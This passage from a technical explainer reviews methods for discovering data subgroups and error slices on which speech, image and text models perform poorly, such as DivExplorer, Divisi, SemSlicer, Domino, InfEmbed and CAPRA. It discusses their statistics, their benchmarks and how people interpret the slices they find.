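Searching tens of thousands of subgroups will turn up some bad ones by chance. Koudounas and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its *t*-value, which compares the difference with the random variation expected, was above 2. Even if the model were equally accurate everywhere, about 2,200 of the 47,736 subgroups would pass. The worst subgroup of commands had a *t*-value of 7.05, which is much too high to be chance if every recording is independent, as the test assumes. But the 3,793 test recordings come from only ten speakers, so the young men in this subgroup could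 be two or three people whose speech the model recognizes poorly.

An earlier paper by the same group shows how the method can help a company choose between models. In *Exploring Subgroup Performance In End-to-End Speech Models*, Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2023) compared the smaller version of wav2vec2 with a larger one on the same commands. Overall accuracy rose from 91.7 to 93.2 percent, but it fell in 32 percent of the subgroups. For men speaking slowly and asking the assistant to activate something, it dropped from 96.8 to 75.8 percent. Switching to HuBERT, a different network about the same size as the smaller wav2vec2, improved accuracy in 97 percent of the subgroups. The subgroups overlap, so the 32 and 97 percent figures don't measure the share of recordings that got worse or better.

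The subgroups can also guide data collection. In *Assessing Speech Model Performance*, Koudounas, Pastor and Baralis (2024) used them to choose new training data. This improved the model more than choosing data at random or by clustering, and it required less data.

### Recordings from the Apollo missions

Koudounas and Giobergia (2024), in *Houston we have a Divergence*, tried the method on radio traffic from NASA's Apollo missions, which is hard for speech recognition systems to transcribe. They ran several sizes of OpenAI's Whisper and described each recording by its speaker, noise, length, pauses and speaking rate. The medium-sized English version had a word error rate of 80 percent, or four mistakes for every five words spoken.

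Its worst subgroup was fast, medium-length speech with little noise, with an error of 83.0 percent. Its best was fast speech by one of the capsule communicators, who talked to the astronauts from the ground, with an error of 76.7 percent. The multilingual version did worst on medium-length messages from a flight director, with a divergence of 2.9 points, and best on a subgroup of Buzz Aldrin's recordings.

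These differences are weak evidence. The *t*-value for the 83.0 percent subgroup was 2.41, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 16 of every 1,000 subgroups. The worst subgroup also had little noise, which is odd because less noise generally went with fewer errors.

Fine-tuning on Apollo recordings had a much clearer effect. It reduced the medium model's error from 80 to 60 percent and the gap between its best and worst subgroups from 6.3 to 1.5 points. The largest model's error fell from 75 to 50 percent, but its gap only narrowed from 3.9 to 3.3 points.

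### Searching thousands of columns

A table made from text can have thousands of columns, too many for an exhaustive search. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) calculate in *Divisi* that 100 yes-or-no features allow over 1.3 million subgroups with up to three conditions. With 5,000 features, there are about 21 billion sets of three.

Divisi, their interactive tool, avoids most of these by starting from a random sample of rows. It considers only subgroups that contain at least one sampled row, and builds them up one condition at a time. The chance that a sample of *n* rows includes a member of a subgroup with support *s* is

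$$1-(1-s)^n$$

A sample of 200 rows has an 87 percent chance of including at least one row from a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of the data, whether the dataset has ten thousand rows or ten million. After each step, Divisi keeps only the 50 best candidates for each ranking criterion, so it can miss conditions that matter only in combination. It finds subgroups on one part of the data and displays their error rates on another, which removes much of the luck that affects DivExplorer's results.

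Sivaraman and colleagues tried Divisi on a collection of prompts that can lead language models to give unsafe answers. Each prompt came with two answers already rated safe or unsafe. They sorted the words in the prompts into 5,000 groups by meaning, and each column of the table recorded whether a prompt contained a word from one group. Searching 75,000 rows took about six seconds.

In one subgroup, where each prompt contained a word from the group "enforcement, personnel" and one from "law, laws", both answers were unsafe for 84 percent of prompts. Divisi lets the user switch off a condition and see the new figure immediately. With only "enforcement, personnel", it was 80 percent, and with only "law, laws", 52 percent, so the high rate came almost entirely from the first condition. Prompts asking for people's addresses had one safe and one unsafe answer 29 percent of the time, compared with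 15.9 percent overall. Among those that also contained "try" or "trying", the figure was over 38 percent.

Thirteen data scientists also used Divisi on an airline's customer survey. Several had expected flight delays to be a main cause of dissatisfaction and were surprised that other complaints, such as the Wi-Fi, came up more often. Five wondered whether some of the conditions appeared by chance or because they were correlated with something else, which the tool did not help them check.

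### Letting a language model fill in the columns

Word columns can't capture everything a developer wants to test. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, give the example of a toxic-comment classifier that seems to make too many mistakes on comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or Turkey instead. Searching for the word "location" found only 6 percent of hotel reviews about location. A longer list of phrases, written after reading many of the reviews, found 65 percent.

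SemSlicer, a tool by Yang and colleagues, lets the user write a criterion in words. A large language model can turn the criterion into a yes-or-no question and label a few examples. A smaller model then answers the question for every row, and the answers form a new column. Yang and colleagues tested 26 criteria on four datasets with known correct answers. In the table below, an F1 score of 100 percent means the model marked exactly the right rows. The costs are estimates for one column on 6,000 online comments.

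| Who fills in the column | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no examples | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Small model, with examples labelled by GPT-4 | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| The same, with a person improving the question | 75.9% | $9.56 |
| Paid crowdworkers | Not tested | $432 |

At these prices, a table with 20 columns costs about $34 with the second method and $8,640 with crowdworkers. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

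Some results were much worse than the averages. With GPT-4's examples, the F1 score was 95 percent for hate speech about trans people but only 30 percent for comments that mention men. Some of the apparent errors came from the human labels. Yang and colleagues checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently marked by mistake and judged that 24 were marked correctly, including comments about Pride that crowdworkers had not counted as referring to gay people.

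An imperfect column can still identify a group on which a model does poorly. The toxicity classifier was right on 93.5 percent of all comments, but on only 75.0 percent of those that human labels linked to Black people. In SemSlicer's version of that group, it was right on 79.0 percent, so the wrongly included comments shrank the gap but didn't hide it. SemSlicer found all seven groups on which the models did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm. Labelling mistakes can also exaggerate a gap, as they did in the false alarm, which was hate speech about gay people. Accuracy was 70.6 percent in the true group but 63.8 percent in SemSlicer's, so the mistakes must have fallen disproportionately on examples that the classifier also got wrong.

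Choosing the criterion can be harder than applying it. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about unequal power between men and women, and a second run with the criterion "power imbalance" produced a more useful group.

### Descriptions of photographs

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) turns photographs into a table using a model that handles both images and text. The model chooses the columns as well as filling them in. It suggests attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, surroundings and lighting. It then makes a fixed list of possible values for each attribute and gives every photograph one value per attribute. The result is a table because every photograph is described by the same attributes. Ordinary image-tagging software might label one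 photograph "beach, dog, sunset" and the next "car, rain", with no shared columns for comparing them.

HiBug2 then searches combinations of values, skipping any with fewer than ten photographs. It removes a subgroup if the model does better on it than on the broader group it belongs to. The search was 510 times faster than checking every combination. It found about 500 subgroups with high error for CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text.

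A classifier can do badly on a group of ten photographs by luck. If it is right 90 percent of the time, it will get at least three wrong in about 7 percent of random groups of ten. In a search of 1,000 such groups, about 70 would look at least 20 points worse than average. *GH-ESD*, a 2025 paper on finding errors in object detection, describes a method in which a language model proposes a reason for failure, a vision-language model finds matching cases, and a separate statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them.

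### Sounds and specialist subjects

Some attributes of a recording can be measured without a language model. *RASMALAI* (2025), a collection of speech in Indian languages, used software to measure pitch, noise, echo and speaking rate, and sorted the measurements into ranges. A language model then turned the ranges into written descriptions. The descriptions are useful for training speech generators, but a subgroup search could use the ranges directly.

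Software can't measure whether someone sounds sarcastic, and models that accept audio may rely on the words instead of the sound. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) points out that an audio-language model can label "I am so happy" as happy from the words alone. A "happy voice" column filled in this way would mark sentences with happy words, including those spoken in a flat or bitter tone. Training raised two models' accuracy on questions about the sound and structure of recordings by 12.8 to 44.4 points, while their accuracy on the words hardly changed.

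Specialist subjects are harder still. In *UA-Bench* (2026), a test on underwater sounds, Qwen2-Audio identified 16 to 21 percent of ship noises, depending on the group of recordings, and Gemma-4-12B about 1 to 2 percent. The test accepted only a single letter as an answer, so some of the failures may come from the format. Even so, nobody should rely on these models to fill in a ship-type column until an expert has labeled a sample to measure how often the model is wrong.

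### Filling in missing metadata

CAPRA, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, developed for medical images, builds such a sample into the method. Hospitals often have scans without the patient's age or the type of camera. CAPRA trains networks to guess these attributes from the image, then corrects their confidence using a small set of patients whose metadata is available. In simplified form, the corrected probability is

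$$q=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,c$$

where *p* is the network's probability for its guess and *c* is how often that guess was right in the small set. If a network is 90 percent sure that a patient is over 55 but such guesses are right only 70 percent of the time, and λ is 0.5, then *q* is 80 percent. For photographs of the retina, most of the benefit came from having metadata for 2 to 5 percent of the data.

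Li and colleagues compared CAPRA's groups with the true metadata and with groups from ExMap, which clusters heatmaps. The last two columns give the difference in the model's performance between groups.

| Images | Attribute | Agreement with true metadata: CAPRA | Agreement: heatmap clusters | True difference | Difference with CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | Age group | 83.3% | 37.4% | 4.9 | 19.0 |
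| Skin lesions | Place on the body | 81.7% | 27.8% | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Direction of the X-ray beam | 70.5% | 84.2% | 6.3 | 22.5 |

CAPRA recovers the first two attributes far better than clustering heatmaps does. For the X-rays, it does worse than clustering heatmaps and slightly worse than clustering the images themselves, which reached 72.2 percent.

The last two columns are more worrying. Li and colleagues score a smaller difference as better, but a hospital checking for unequal treatment needs the true difference. CAPRA made the difference between age groups look almost four times as large as it was, and the difference between places on the body a third as large. Its groups could help decide where to collect real metadata, but they can't be used to measure how unfair a model is. Li and colleagues also warn against treating the guesses as a patient's actual attributes.

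A similar system for speech tries to recognise difficult recordings without asking speakers for personal details. *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) uses full metadata to find the worst subgroups, then trains a network to assign new recordings to them. With two subgroups, the F1 score was 88 percent for spoken commands and 83 percent for LibriSpeech. With five, it fell to 77 and 50 percent. The 88 percent is weak evidence that the system can work without personal details, because neither of the two command subgroups involved any. One consisted of commands about heat with few words and no location, and the network was given the number of words.

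### Causes that have no column

A subgroup search can't find a cause that nobody recorded. If the table for the horse photographs had columns for breed, rider and weather but none for copyright tags, the search might attribute the model's behavior to whichever of these happened to correlate with the tag.

HiBug2 partly addresses the problem of missing columns by showing the model pairs of photographs and asking how they differ. A pair in which only one photograph has a tag might produce the missing column, but only if the model mentions such a small line of text. Divisi's users can see which errors none of their chosen subgroups cover, and look through those examples for new patterns. Clustering the examples by their embeddings can suggest groups without a list of attributes, though someone then has to work out what the members of each group have in common.

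An attribute in the table can also be a proxy for one that is missing. In LibriSpeech, the error for short, fast recordings with few pauses was 17.3 percent for women and 9.9 percent for men. The speakers read from different audiobooks, so the gap may be due to the women having harder sentences. *AfriBED* (2026), a dataset for testing speech recognition in African languages, rules out this explanation by having men and women, and native and non-native speakers, read the same sentences. This works for a new test set, but not for recordings a company already has.

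### Did the model use the attribute?

A high error rate for fast speech doesn't show that speed caused the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that descriptions from a separate language model aren't connected to the internal workings of the model under study, and looks for errors in concept bottleneck models instead. These models first score an input for a list of named concepts, then compute their answer from the scores, so the scores that serve as the table's columns are part of the decision. As with the bird classifier with prototypes, someone has to build the model this way from the start.

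Another option is to check whether an existing model represents the attribute. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, trained small classifiers to predict facts about speakers from the embeddings in wav2vec2 and a similar network, WavLM. Their first classifiers did well on familiar speakers and badly on new ones because they had learned to recognise individuals. The same could happen with the ten speakers of the spoken commands. Herron and colleagues then added a penalty for information that identified a particular person.

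The embeddings contained information about gender, age, dialect and whether the person was a native speaker. Ethnicity was barely detectable in some models and undetectable in others, and socio-economic background was not consistently detectable in any. After the models were trained for transcription, gender and age became much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect and native-speaker status remained detectable. Herron and colleagues suggest that dialect affects which sounds and pauses people use, which matters for transcription, whereas gender and age mainly affect the voice.

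If an attribute has disappeared from the later layers, the model is unlikely to be using it there, though it may have affected earlier steps. If the attribute is still present, the model may or may not be using it. Herron and colleagues leave open how much of this information transcription needs.

Developers can test some attributes more directly by changing them. If a search links errors to fast speech, a developer can slow the same recordings down and run the model again. If the model then makes fewer errors, speed itself was at least part of the problem. If the errors remain, the cause is more likely something that goes with fast speech, such as slurred consonants, which slowing a recording does not fix.

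## When is a cluster of images, recordings or texts a meaningful subpopulation?

A bank can define a group of applicants by a rule, such as "under 30 with no late payments". Anyone can apply this rule to a new applicant and get the same answer. A cluster, however, begins as a list of members. If a program groups 60 street photographs because their embeddings are close together, someone has to look at them and decide what they have in common. Software can assign a new photograph to the cluster with the nearest centre, but a company can't send a driver to take more photographs of the same kind until someone has described what they show.

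Clusters are still useful because they can reveal a cause that nobody has recorded as a column in a table. According to Chen and colleagues, early methods for images clustered a model's failures and then described the clusters, because nobody had labelled the images' attributes. Their tool, HiBug2, starts with the attributes instead.

### Slice discovery

Researchers call a subpopulation a slice when they are interested in a model's errors on it. Collapsed lungs are a standard example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A model trained on these X-rays can learn to rely on the drain and miss patients who don't have one yet. Hospital records may not mention the drain.

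Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, turned the search for such groups into a formal problem. A method receives a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. It returns several functions ψ, each of which marks every example as in or out of a group. The true slices *S* are groups that an expert would recognise and on which the classifier does worse than elsewhere by some set margin. The method succeeds if, for every true slice, at least one of its functions meets the condition

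$$P(S=1\mid\psi=1)>\beta$$

More than a fraction β of the marked examples must belong to the true slice. Suppose β is 0.8 and the true slice is X-rays that show collapsed lungs without drains. A function that marks ten X-rays passes if nine of them belong to the slice, even if the data contain 300 more that it didn't mark.

Their method, Domino, has three steps:

1. **Embed the examples.** For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which gives images and phrases embeddings in the same space. For X-rays and brain recordings, it uses similar networks trained on pairs of recordings and doctors' reports.
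2. **Fit a mixture model.** This assumes that each example comes from one of several clusters, and that each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions.
3. **Describe each cluster.** Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding matches the result best.

The mixture model gives example *i* a score for each cluster *j*:

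$$P(j)\;P(z_i\mid j)\;P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding, *y<sub>i</sub>* the true label and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* the prediction. The setting γ determines how much weight the label and prediction get. Suppose the classifier missed a collapsed lung, and the X-ray's embedding fits cluster A twice as well as cluster B. In A, half the X-rays show a collapsed lung and the classifier calls half of them healthy. In B, both shares are 90 percent. If the clusters are equally large and γ is 0, A is the better match by 2 to 1. If γ is 1, B is the better match by 0.81 to 0.50. At Domino's default of 10, the embedding would have to fit A more than 100,000 times as well for the X-ray to be assigned to A. Ratios that large do occur with embeddings of hundreds of numbers, so appearance still matters, but the default strongly favors grouping errors of the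 same type.

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they already knew the slice. They had made some slices rare in the training data, given others wrong labels, and tied others to a misleading feature like the drain. Domino found 36 percent of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23 percent. For photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first among thousands was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of slice.

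For photographs, CLIP's embeddings outperformed the classifier's own by nearly 15 percentage points on the main measure. The gap was much smaller for slices tied to a misleading feature. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a classifier relying on such a feature probably represents it internally. For other slices, CLIP's embeddings may capture a similarity that the classifier's do not.

### Rival definitions of coherence

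A useful slice should be coherent, meaning that its members belong together. Researchers have measured this in at least four ways:

| Criterion | A group is coherent if | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Its members have similar embeddings | Whether the errors have the same cause |
| Influence | The same training examples helped or harmed the predictions | Whether anyone can describe the group |
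| Compactness | Its members are one another's nearest neighbours | Whether they are just near-copies |
| Agreement | People describe it in the same way | Whether the description is true of the model |

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) requires the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason" and defines that reason in terms of the training data. A training example's influence on a test example is how much the test error would change if developers retrained the model without that training example. Listing these influences for every test example gives something like an explanation matrix, with one column per training example instead of one per feature. The rows share these columns, because training photograph 300 is the same photograph in every row.

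Retraining the model for every column would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate the influences from gradients. Their method, InfEmbed, compresses each row to about 100 numbers and runs k-means on the result. In the simplest case, which uses only the network's last layer, two examples tend to share a cluster if this product is large:

$$\bigl[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\bigr]\times\bigl[x\cdot x'\bigr]$$

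The *x*s are the examples' embeddings and the *p*s are the predicted probabilities. Each *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network assigns a 90 percent probability of "cat" to a photograph of a dog. Then *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9), with the dog class first. For two such dogs, the first bracket is 1.62. For one such dog and a cat misclassified as a dog with the same probability, it is −1.62. The dog and the cat therefore end up in different groups even if they look alike.

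InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and slice type. It also found groups that people would be unlikely to form, such as an ImageNet slice that mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most harmed these predictions all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. This clue helps a developer, but Wang and colleagues note that the user still has to work out which feature of the harmful images caused the harm.

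The common cause may also lie outside the model. In one test, a news classifier was right on only 3 percent of a slice of 139 stories, most of them labeled "science and technology". It usually predicted "business", and the stories were about things like Intel's profits, so many of the labels may have been wrong.

Compactness addresses a different weakness. Imagine a series of photographs of a face turning slowly from left to right. Each is similar to the next, but the two ends are far apart, so a measure of overall spread would rate the series as incoherent. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each example to its nearest neighbours and count the links that stay inside the group:

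$$\text{compactness}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

The value *q<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. Four photographs with eight links among them score 2, and four with two links score 0.5.

Yu and colleagues compared the measures on photographs of faces. Blond men are a narrower group than blond people, so they should be more coherent, but the variance of their embeddings was higher (39.6 compared with 36.2). Compactness, however, rose every time they narrowed a group. Their method for finding slices looks for groups with many errors and high compactness. On part of Domino's benchmark, 47 to 61 percent of the method's top ten examples belonged to the true slice, compared with 36 to 53 percent for Domino.

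A high compactness score doesn't always indicate a shared idea. A hundred frames from one video of a street would score very well. As with Domino, the score also depends on a separate network's embeddings.

### What people concluded from slices

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to true conclusions. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). They made 60 slices, 12 for each kind: four with Domino, four with a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four by picking at random from the photographs where the network had missed the object.

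The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 photographs, with the network's errors marked, and described the kind of photograph they thought the network did badly on. They also selected the photographs that matched their description and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

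Johnson and colleagues then checked these hypotheses against a larger set of photographs. One hypothesis was that the network did badly on broccoli on pizza. They used CLIP to rank the broccoli photographs by similarity to that description, then went through the top of the list by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of broccoli. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

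| Source of the slice | Photographs that matched the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on its slices were wrong. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors was small enough to be due to chance. People who saw random errors were right about a third of the time, perhaps because common problems, such as small or half-hidden objects, show up in almost any sample of errors.

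The participants found slices from both tools easier to describe than random errors, but across the two tools, the number of photographs that matched a participant's hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60 percent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent overall.

Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools, and each gave a different one for 30 percent. Even agreement wouldn't prove much, since the same 20 photographs can mislead three people in the same way.

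The checks were approximate. The network detected the broccoli in 88 percent of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58 percent of all broccoli photographs, so Johnson and colleagues compared each hypothesis with photographs that CLIP had also selected. Their main findings held when they changed the procedure. However, the participants weren't experts on the subject of the photographs, and a radiologist might interpret a slice of X-rays better than a student interprets a slice of broccoli photographs.

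### Why a convincing slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues suspect that these tools mislead people because they look for errors. The tools can return an unrepresentative sample of a group on which the model does perfectly well. One of their examples is a car company that suspects its model of missing stop signs in snow. Here is how that could go wrong, with invented numbers and a model that is right on 90 percent of all photographs:

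| Photographs | Number | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy, in the slice | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Snowy, not in the slice | 380 | 25 | 93.4% |
| All snowy photographs | 400 | 40 | 90% |

The model is as accurate on snowy photographs as it is overall. But someone who sees only the slice will conclude that it fails in snow, because every photograph in the slice shows snow and the model got three quarters of them wrong. The company might then delay its launch in cold regions or pay for thousands of snowy photographs without solving the problem.

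The slice may still contain a real problem. Twenty snowy photographs chosen at random would almost never include 15 errors. Either the tool picked them because they were errors, or they share something narrower than snow, such as snow stuck to the sign. New photographs can help tell which. If the model also does badly on new photographs that fall into the same cluster, the cluster is real and "snow" is the wrong name for it. But the program must assign the new photographs by appearance alone. Domino also uses the true and predicted labels, so it could fill the cluster with new errors.

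The same caution applies to published slices. Yu and colleagues found a slice of X-rays of ill patients on which a model was 31.5 percent accurate, compared with 45.5 percent across all X-rays of ill patients. The X-rays they sampled from the slice were all frontal views. These results don't show that the model does worse on frontal views in general, because the 31.5 percent was measured only on the slice.

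Testing the description requires all the snowy photographs, or at least a fair sample of them. For text, Yang and colleagues recommend using slice discovery to suggest a hypothesis and their tool SemSlicer to collect every example that fits it. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a partial solution for object detectors that clusters the errors and then adds nearby correct detections. This makes the accuracy figure fairer, but it would leave out any correctly handled snowy scenes that look different from the errors.

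The statistical test in *GH-ESD* checks whether errors become more common as objects score higher for a description such as "bicycle at night". If snow were the problem, the car company's model should do worse in a blizzard than after a light dusting. But a description passes if errors rise steeply over any one stretch of scores. A stretch can contain as few as five objects, so a few chance errors could make a description pass.

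The same paper introduced a benchmark of 42 slices that three vision researchers had defined from the errors of real models. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. For object detection, GH-ESD's precision among its top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. But the developers had replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so every remaining error belonged to a slice the researchers had already defined. This makes the task easier than finding unknown problems in a real model.

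### One set of recordings, several valid groupings

Even with perfect measurements, there may be more than one right answer. Suppose a bank has four recorded calls:

| Call | Request | Emotion | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost card | Angry | Street |
| 2 | Lost card | Calm | Office |
| 3 | Refund | Angry | Office |
| 4 | Refund | Calm | Street |

There are three ways to divide four calls into two pairs, and all three make sense here. The team that replaces cards would put calls 1 and 2 together. A manager looking for unhappy customers would pair 1 with 3, and an engineer who suspects that traffic noise causes errors would pair 1 with 4.

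Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AudioLens*, built a benchmark in which a model receives a set of recordings and an instruction in words for grouping them. The model has to work out how many groups there are and which recordings belong to each. The researchers generated the speech from bank queries, court cases, company reports and dialogues. They varied the voices, emotions and background sounds at random so that none of these would indicate the topic.

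The main score, the adjusted Rand index, is based on how often the model's grouping and the answer key agree on whether two recordings belong together. Perfect agreement scores 100 and random grouping scores about 0. In the example with four calls, a perfect grouping by emotion would score −50 if the answer key grouped the calls by request.

Huang and colleagues' model, AudioLens-R1, scored 44.8 overall, compared with 31.8 for the best existing model. GPT-4o, working from transcripts, scored 28.4 overall but −1.5 when the task was to group by emotion, because a transcript loses most of the tone of voice. AudioLens-R1 scored 39.0 on emotion, but it had trained on the same kind of artificial speech as the test. In real calls, anger probably goes with some requests more than others, so the groupings would be harder to separate.

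Ordinary clustering also follows an implicit instruction, because the choice of embedding determines what "similar" means before k-means starts. Embeddings of transcripts will tend to group the four calls by request, while embeddings designed to recognise speakers will group them by voice.

### Groups that don't match the metadata

Two recent studies show that researchers can't judge a cluster by how well it matches the metadata, because some meaningful groups are not already known.

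Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, divided medical images into 15 groups using a version of Domino that doesn't need the true labels. They first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and let the classifier learn to rely on them. Comparing accuracy on X-rays with and without the lines didn't reveal most of the differences that the tag caused. Grouping the X-rays with Domino revealed these differences, although Domino had no information about either mark.

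A later test used real X-rays without added marks. The classifier, which looked for enlarged hearts, was about 90 percent accurate on most of the discovered groups but below 60 percent on some. Accuracy varied much less between groups based on metadata, such as age and sex. The discovered groups didn't match the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. In photographs of skin lesions, the discovered groups matched the lesion's size and colour, but not the patient's sex.

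These larger differences are weaker evidence than they look. Even by chance, the gap between the best and worst of 15 groups will usually be larger than the gap between two groups. The method also uses the classifier's predictions to form the groups. In the skin data, one group had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the classifier was right on only 5 percent of them, so it must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. Because malignant lesions are rare, almost any group made up mostly of lesions the classifier called malignant will have low accuracy. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the lesions in this group share a visual feature, though they may.

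*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) compared clusters of text with metadata withheld from the program. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.64 for tweets from different disasters but only 0.27 for documents about defence and security. Every dataset had more clusters than metadata groups, so one metadata group may contain several kinds of text.

They used the clusters to decide where a model needed more training examples, then had a language model write them. This improved the results on the defence documents, even though the clusters looked little like the known groups. When they replaced the clusters with random groups, the score for the worst metadata group fell from 60.5 to 58.7, and the average across the kinds of name the model had to find fell from 66.5 to 63.9. The clusters therefore contained useful information that random groups did not.

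### Meaningful for what?

Whether a group is meaningful depends on what someone plans to do with it, and so does the right test:

| Purpose | What the members need to share | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model | The cause of their errors | Add training examples for the group and compare the gain with that for a random group |
| Warn users | A description that users can apply | Measure accuracy on all new cases that fit the description |
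| Check for unfair treatment | A characteristic such as age or sex | Use recorded metadata, whether or not the clusters match it |
| Understand the model's decisions | The reason for the output | Change the supposed reason and see whether the output changes |

The slice of snakes and clocks could help with repairing the model, but a warning label describing it would confuse people. "Women over 60" is a meaningful group for a fairness check even if their images are scattered across every cluster.

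The purpose also determines whether a group has to include every matching example. *CB-SLICE* favours small, uniform slices because a broad group such as blond men may contain separate problems, for example with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks. Small slices suit a developer who wants to fix each problem. A company deciding whether to switch off a product in snow needs to know the model's performance across all snowy scenes, including those it handles well.

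Letting the model define the groups, as SUBPLEX does when it groups cases by their attributions, still assumes a purpose, which is to understand the model's decisions. Searching for errors would give different groups. For example, the horse pictures with copyright tags that SpRAy found were a meaningful group because the classifier relied on the tag, but a search for high error rates would miss them because the classifier usually got them right. At best, the search might return horses without a tag, and a person looking at those pictures would have to notice that the tag was missing.

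Whatever the purpose, a cluster should reappear when someone repeats the analysis with new examples or a different random seed, and its members should have more in common than a random sample would. These tests can rule out a cluster that is only an accident of the data, but all three ways of grouping the bank's calls would pass, so the tests don't help in choosing between them.

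## Do visual tools rebuilt for images and text help people understand models?

Several teams have built tools for images and text with much the same layout as SUBPLEX. A program sorts examples into groups, a map displays the groups, and another panel helps the user work out what the members of each group have in common. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers, and *VISLIX* does it for object detectors, which find things in a photograph and draw a box around each one. *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) does it for text. Jun Yuan had also worked on SUBPLEX.

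| | SUBPLEX | AttributionScanner | VISLIX | iSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row is | A case, such as a loan applicant | A photograph | A detection error | A document |
| The columns are | Attributions of named features | Features inside the network | Features from a separate network | Words, word lists and measures such as length |
| Groups come from | K-means | K-means | An algorithm that looks for dense areas | Rules such as "contains *island*" |
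| The user learns about a group from | Bars | Synthesised pictures | Written explanations | Counts of how often each word raised or lowered the output |

The grouping and the map survived the move to images, but the bars did not, because the new columns have no names.

### Pictures instead of bars

AttributionScanner starts from a grid inside the network. By its last layers, the widely used network ResNet-50 has reduced a standard photograph to 7 by 7 cells, with 2,048 numbers describing each cell. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, uses gradients to estimate how much each cell raised the score of the predicted class. AttributionScanner rescales these estimates so that they add up to 1, then uses them as weights in an average:

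$$F_W=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}F_{ij}$$

Here *F<sub>ij</sub>* is the list of numbers for one cell and *W<sub>ij</sub>* is that cell's weight. Suppose each cell has only two numbers, one for "dog" and one for "text". A photograph has a dog in one cell, (4, 0), and a copyright tag in another, (0, 6). If Grad-CAM gives the dog 90 percent of the weight and the tag 10 percent, the weighted average is (3.6, 0.6). With the weights reversed, it is (0.4, 5.4). So the same photograph gets a very different row depending on which part the network used.

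Moving the dog to the other side of the picture changes neither result, because the average doesn't record where a cell was. The results are shared columns, so k-means could now group the two dogs from the six-pixel example and put the tag by itself.

However, the rows are not attributions, because the weights depend on which cells mattered, not which of the 2,048 numbers in those cells did. If the important cell contains a brown dog, both its colour and its shape enter the average, even if the network used only one of them. Rescaling the weights also removes any information about how strong the evidence was.

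The program then uses UMAP to place the photographs on a flat map and runs k-means on their positions. It keeps increasing the number of groups until the members of each are similar enough to the group's average. The default threshold is an average cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means that two lists of numbers are proportional. Because k-means uses the map positions, a distorted map can change the groups, unlike in SUBPLEX. The similarity check offers some protection because it uses the full lists, but it can't detect that UMAP has split one natural group in two.

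The program synthesises a picture to describe each group. It starts from the average of the group's photographs and adjusts the pixels until the network's features for the picture are close to the group's average row. The picture then fills the group's area on the map, so the map looks like a mosaic. Synthesising 50 pictures took less than three minutes on one graphics card.

### Grey hair and water birds

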